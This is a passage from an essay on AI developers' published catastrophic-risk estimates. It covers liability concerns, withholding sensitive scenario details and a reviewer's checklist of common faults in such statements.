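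Liability is a more serious concern. If the grid attack happened, the victims' lawyers could point out that the developer had put its probability at 1 in 10,000 and released the model anyway. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily if they had weighed lives against the cost of safety. A developer could reasonably conclude that estimating the probability would increase its legal risk.

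But a verbal rating also shows that the developer knew of the danger, and in American lawsuits the other side can usually obtain internal estimates anyway. A numerical estimate can also help the developer. American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a safeguard that costs $1 million a year would prevent the grid attack, which accounts for 0.2 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the safeguard is worth $2 million a year. This calculation gives the developer a good defence if it bought the safeguard but hurts its case if it did nothing, which is probably fair. Viscusi's result is still a reason for legislators to protect estimates made in good faith, because otherwise the most careful developers may face the largest awards.

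A risk statement might also help attackers if it describes the steps of an attack or reports that a particular filter misses a third of dangerous requests. The totals, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a grid attack, would hardly help them. A developer can keep the details in a version for reviewers and publish only the eight entries, with vaguer scenario names if necessary.

The White House order is a precedent for withholding some information. It directs agencies to publish the models behind their influential findings, but exempts the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets. It also protects national security and confidential business information. Exemptions like these are easy to abuse, so the totals should still include any scenario the developer withholds. The page should include the number of scenarios left out of the public version, and a reviewer who has seen the full list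 should confirm that the totals match it.

### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should start by recalculating the totals from the scenario list, which takes a few minutes and exposes several of these faults. To find the others, they will need the working papers.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The scope is incomplete | The same figure could describe one model over six months or ten models over a year |
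| The unit doesn't match the limit | The limit counts injuries or dollars, but the statement counts only deaths |
| The author has reported a median as the expected loss | The figure is zero, or far below the sum of deaths times probability |
| The "cautious" estimate isn't cautious | The upper percentile lies below the mean |
| Safety margins are hidden in the inputs | The working papers call inputs "conservative" but give no means |
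| One scenario dominates and the page doesn't mention it | Removing that scenario cuts the expected loss by more than half |
| The author has adjusted a scenario to meet a limit | Its death toll lies just below the threshold, or its estimate changed after the first calculation |
| The statement treats omitted scenarios as impossible | The total equals the sum of the listed scenarios |
| The author has assumed independence without checking | A tiny probability is the product of many moderate ones, with no mention of a shared cause |
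| The band leaves out most of the doubt | It reflects sampling error but not disagreement between experts or models |
| The worst case is really a planning scenario | The reviewer can make it deadlier by changing one assumption |
| The figures are too precise | The result has more digits than the estimates behind it |
| The author has dropped an inconvenient entry | It is missing without a reason, or the reason would apply equally to entries that remain |
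| The statement is out of date | The model, its tools, its users or its safeguards no longer match the scope |
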